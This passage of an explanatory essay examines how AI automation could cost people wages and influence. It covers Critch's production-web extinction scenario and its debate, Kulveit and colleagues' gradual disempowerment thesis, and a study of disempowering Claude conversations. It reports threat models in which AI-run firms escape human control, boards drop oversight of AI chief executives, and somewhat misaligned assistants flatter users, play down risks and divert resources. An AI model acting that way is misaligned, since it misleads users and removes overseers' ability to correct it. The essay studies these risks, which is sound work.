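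Restrepo doubts that such preferences will hold against much better machines. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never tires, and asks whether people would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best treatment because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive where people want a result, such as a cure, but weaker where the person doing the work is part of what they want, as with an athlete or a singer at a friend's wedding.

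Labour's share of income depends partly on whether some services will always need a person. Suppose that everyone, including the owners of computers, always spent 10% of their income on services that by definition only a person can provide. Wages would then grow with the economy, and labour's share could not fall below 10%. Restrepo's result requires that enough computing can always substitute for a person. Nobody knows how much people would spend on human company and performance if everything else were cheap, though Klarna's premium human service is a small early test.

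Physical work is the other kind of work that people might keep. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on an old observation in robotics, that computers manage difficult reasoning more easily than the movement and perception of a small child. It adds to Restrepo's model essential physical tasks that take a very large amount of computing power to automate. If computing power eventually stops growing, a high enough requirement is sufficient to keep people in these jobs. If it grows without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential task can't be automated with any amount of computing power, which is a much stronger claim. Robotaxis show that a physical task can be hard to automate for years and then be automated.

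*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which data from one task help machines learn related ones, much as recordings of warehouse robots gripping boxes might help a robot unload a lorry. If a chain of such links connects every task to every other, machines eventually do them all, even those for which data are much less useful. Without these links, some tasks may never be automated. The model does not predict when machines would take over every task.

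For now, the growth of AI depends on physical work, as the data centre construction jobs show. Electricians and builders are doing well because machines cannot wire a building. But AI could hurt them long before robots can do their work. If large numbers of office workers lost their jobs, many would retrain for manual work, and manual pay would fall unless investment created enough work for them. The fitters in the kitchen economy lost 44% of their wage this way, although no machine could fit a kitchen.

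## Whether losing work means losing influence

If machines did nearly all the work and labour's share of income fell towards zero, people might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments. But they might not keep their influence over companies and governments, because people who only receive money have less to bargain with than workers do. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep them healthy and employed.

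### How a production web could form

Andrew Critch described the production web in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story ends in human extinction, although no single person, company or machine causes it.

1. Technology companies sell management software that studies a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle disputes between colleagues.
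2. Firms in nearly every industry use the software to replace managers, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders and utilities join up with robot factories that can make almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
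4. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they relied on.
5. The firms still have boards, but the directors can no longer tell whether their company is serving people or only keeping them content. The courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
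6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals do not include human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

The experiments with AI-run shops suggest that even the second step is some way off. The law also keeps people in charge of many companies, since Delaware requires directors to be human, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*. But human directors may cost their company money by using their authority. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines a board overruling its AI and the share price collapsing because the AI had the better strategy. Drexler expected senior decision makers to keep their authority, and in Critch's story they do keep formal authority.

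### Why stopping one company might not help

Critch wrote two variations on the story, both ending in extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the other, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries loosen theirs too or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that doing so would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them.

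Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it survives disturbances and does not depend on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

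In the production web, competition pushes companies to keep automating. If one company refuses, another takes its customers, so reforming or closing a single company achieves little. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that avoid harming people.

Critch chose how each of his three stories ends, so their shared ending is weak evidence that such an ending is hard to avoid. His claim depends on competition pushing towards automation in every important industry, but in real industries competition sometimes protects workers. Some participants would also be hard to replace. For example, only a few companies make the most advanced computer chips, so a rule binding all of them could slow the process far more than a rule binding one haulage firm.

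### Would a loyal firm abandon its shareholders?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenged the story in the discussion below the post. He agreed that a firm whose AI did what shareholders wanted would also automate fully, trade quickly and invest heavily, but he argued that it would still hand over its profits when the shareholders asked for them. If food ran short, a loyal AI chief executive would work as hard to secure food for the owners as to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano asked which decision would lead such a firm to act against its shareholders' interests.

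He also thought that preserving human values would cost too little for competition to eliminate them. People spend some of their income on living, so their wealth grows more slowly than that of a machine-run firm that reinvests everything. Suppose that wealth grows in proportion to the share of returns its owner reinvests, and that the average owner reinvests 99%. By the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, an owner's wealth has grown by a factor of

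10,000^(share reinvested ÷ 0.99).

| Share of returns reinvested | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share of all wealth (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000× | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900× | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070× | 11% |
| 50% | 105× | 1% |
| 0% | 1× | 0.01% |

Christiano estimated that the share of an owner who reinvests 95% of returns would fall by about half. On these assumptions it falls by less than a third. An owner who spends half of the returns becomes about a hundred times richer but keeps only a hundredth of the original share of the world's wealth, and so could live very well but have almost no economic influence. The calculation leaves out anyone who owns nothing at the start and assumes that nobody seizes the owners' property. Christiano named war and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways this kind of competition could do harm.

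Critch replied that the directors would make the fatal decision themselves. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without these meetings. The AI may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they accept this to keep up with their rivals. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they cannot agree to do so, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

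He added that alignment is a matter of degree and that small losses can accumulate. If each of a million successive steps preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, practically nothing would remain.

The story about the boards answers Christiano's question, and it resembles what has already happened at several AI laboratories, whose heads have called for a joint slowdown while their companies continue to race. The arithmetic is less convincing because it depends on nobody correcting the errors along the way. Shareholders who can still demand a dividend or replace the AI have a way to correct them.

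Christiano answered that a system which pleases its owners one decision at a time while drifting away from what they really want is misaligned, and that alignment research exists to prevent this. The two men therefore disagreed partly about what "misaligned" means. They also seem to have had different ideas of how much work it would take to review an AI's conduct. A firm would gain little by skipping a review that a small team could finish in two days, but many firms would be tempted to skip one that took a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

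Critch was less successful in explaining why firms that care only about production would defeat firms that also care about people. He suggested that the production-only firms would cooperate unusually well because they all want the same thing. Christiano replied that an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would discourage this kind of cooperation. Critch said that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but ordinary profit-seeking firms would do that too.

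Another participant doubted that governments would do nothing. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced over $54 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in annual output at the time. If their AI advisers told the truth, their leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and few enough governments would be involved to make a deal possible. This is a strong argument against the story's last step, though a weaker one against the earlier steps, in which people lose control but nobody's life is yet in danger.

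### Could AI systems make the bargain themselves?

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, asked whether loyal AI systems could solve the bargaining problem for their owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies earn 3 each if both keep their checks and 1 each if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. The companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI laboratories, so without an agreement both drop their checks.

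Now suppose that one company's AI can make a binding promise to keep the checks if, and only if, the rival makes the same promise. If the rival refuses, both drop their checks and earn 1, as they would have done anyway. If the rival accepts, both earn 3. The promise is worth making even if the rival will probably refuse, because a refusal leaves the company no worse off.

Kosoy's argument would rule out much of the danger if AI systems could make such promises and verify them easily. But boards might give up their checks before that becomes possible. A bargain between companies can also hurt everyone else, as happened when the pricing programs learned to keep prices high. Kosoy agreed that these questions needed more research, and Critch wanted more researchers to work on bargaining methods before companies came to depend on them. They differed mainly over how much of that work people could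 leave to AI systems.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case that does not depend on companies forming a closed web. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of their power to do so comes from being needed, and AI could remove that need.

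American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and can afford it because their own employer pays them. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies have little reason to make what former workers want.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this limit on power and could help a government stop a protest before it starts.

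The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to material without human help, and could keep a harmful belief in circulation however much damage it did.

When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to defend their influence in others. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and then earn more under the friendlier rules. This can happen without anyone planning the overall result, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may remain rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid people for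 land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs.

The historical part of this argument is plausible for democracies, but being needed has often failed to give people influence. Slave owners depended on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. Dependence on labour gives the powerful a reason to keep workers alive and productive, but workers usually had to organise and fight to gain political rights. People without jobs can organise too, though they have no work to withhold.

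### Ownership

The most direct objection is that people will still own the machines. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, raises it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, companies can make more copies until competition pushes pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever remains. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, since a person can let an AI invest on their behalf without supervising it.

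The law could help humans keep ownership. Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run but people would have to own. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate identifying the corporation and, through it, the human owner.

This argument answers the fear that machines will take everything, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no assets. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital and that economic power would become very concentrated. Even the owners may not keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument based on England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

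### Votes, pensioners and oil

Pensioners show that people can stop working and keep their political influence. In many democracies they vote at higher rates than young adults, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. But they live among workers, who pay much of the cost of pensions, often have elderly parents, and expect to grow old themselves. If a country's whole population lived on pensions, its government would have no workers to answer to. Many pensioners also feel that they earned their payments through decades of work, which a generation that had never worked could not claim.

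A government that does not need its citizens' taxes might resemble those of countries with large oil revenues, which political scientists call rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token, takes the comparison too far when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public services and jobs for citizens. These two countries are better evidence that a population can be fairly comfortable with little political power. Their many foreign workers are essential to the economy but have even less influence than citizens.

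Norway is an exception to the pattern. It was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive large revenues that do not come from taxing wages. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them for nearly everything except the oil revenue, so it tests only a small part of the argument.

### Redistribution and AI advisers

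Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because it solves an economic problem by making people rely more on the state. A government that collected its money from a few AI companies would no longer depend on taxes from its citizens' wages. Its citizens would rely on its payments, and it could threaten to stop paying those who oppose it.

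*Position* concludes that governments should pass such a tax early, while they still have a reason to care about workers. Norway's experience fits this advice. But a later government can repeal the tax, so passing it early helps only if voters can still remove a government that repeals it. Redistribution therefore protects people's influence only if their votes continue to count, which is itself in dispute.

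AI could also increase ordinary people's influence. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests and tells them truthfully what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues include similar AI delegates among their remedies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that such systems could represent people in lawmaking they lack the capacity to handle themselves. It also argues that commitments to keep people involved in important decisions will need the force of law, because competition would otherwise push people out.

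Good advisers would help most where people lose influence because they do not understand what is going on, and less where people understand but have nothing to bargain with. The quality of the adviser also matters, as it did in Anthropic's test market, and a company or government could probably afford a better one than most citizens could.

### Who would lose influence

Davidson's main criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues do not show how everyone would lose power. He agrees that most people could, since governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they did not need. But he argues that a few dozen people would still control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment worked, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, strong reason to protect their power, and few enough rivals to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite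 well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

The difference may not matter much to someone outside that small group, but it does matter for policy. If the danger is that a few people end up with all the power, keeping humans formally in charge does not help, because those few are human.

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the story he doubted. In it, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds of others adapt them for customers. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. Many decide it is fine for AI systems to use some resources for their own purposes, and those who object use AI less and so fall behind. Everyone's share shrinks, including that of the rich, because few people want to hear that it is happening. Davidson found this version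 more persuasive than he had expected. Unlike the original, it depends on AI systems that are somewhat misaligned and on customers who choose them anyway.

### Whether people would stop it

Gradual change leaves time for resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. Their expectations alone can change events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. Workers who expect to lose their jobs could strike or vote for bans years before machines can replace them.

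Resistance has already begun on a small scale, as when drivers rallied against Waymo in Atlanta. Resistance is most likely to work early, while employers still lose money when people strike. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people may notice and resist, but they expect protest to become less effective as governments depend less on human cooperation. They also warn that a country that restrains AI on its own may fall behind countries that do not.

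People can also hand over decisions without losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. A company that lets AI run its warehouses can take the work back if it still has people who know how to do it and can withstand the disruption. Both conditions may become harder to meet over time. Some doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies found fewer growths when they worked without it, and a firm whose rivals are all automated might not survive a month of slow deliveries.

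Estimates of the overall danger are personal judgements. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, rival cultures would race to surrender control of their technology until humanity died out. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. 80,000 Hours considers the likelihood very uncertain, and one of the reasons it lists not to worry is that advanced AI might help people solve the problem.

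### Disempowerment in real AI conversations

There is now some evidence about a related but much smaller effect, the influence of AI on individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

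The study counts people as disempowered in a particular situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Researchers usually cannot tell what a user's values are from a chat, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. This potential is high if, for instance, Claude confirms a delusion or the user repeatedly lets it make personal decisions.

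A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
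|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The most common serious problem therefore appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. Some users sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and regretted it at once. Actual harm was probably more common than the signs of it suggest, since many people who regret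 following advice never tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models, changes in who left ratings, and changes in how freely people discussed their problems may all have contributed. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Those who had adopted a distorted belief also gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones, often because they regretted what they had done.

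These ratings give some support to Davidson's picture of customers who prefer flattering assistants. Training models only to please users in the short term could make the problem worse. But the researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither reliably discouraged disempowering answers nor strongly favoured them.

The study bears only indirectly on gradual disempowerment, because it measures what happens to a person within a single conversation. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether companies and governments still need people and respond to them. Someone who lets Claude write his love letters may have a secure job and a vote that counts, while someone who has lost her job to a machine may get excellent advice from Claude and still have no influence over her former employer or her government. The study also covers only one company's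 product and cannot track users across conversations.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between losing work and losing influence. Before AI systems replace people outright, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people who work alone. If the people in these teams let the AI make the judgements, their work may stop reflecting their values even though they are still employed. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, someone wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the authorities, so an AI drafts the comment and gets the person's position wrong. If this happened to thousands of people, officials would receive many letters from the public without learning what the public wanted.

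Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the larger change by measuring AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much elections and other democratic procedures still influence what governments do. The corporate decisions made by AI would be hard to count, because minutes don't show whether a director who approved every AI recommendation had thought each one through.
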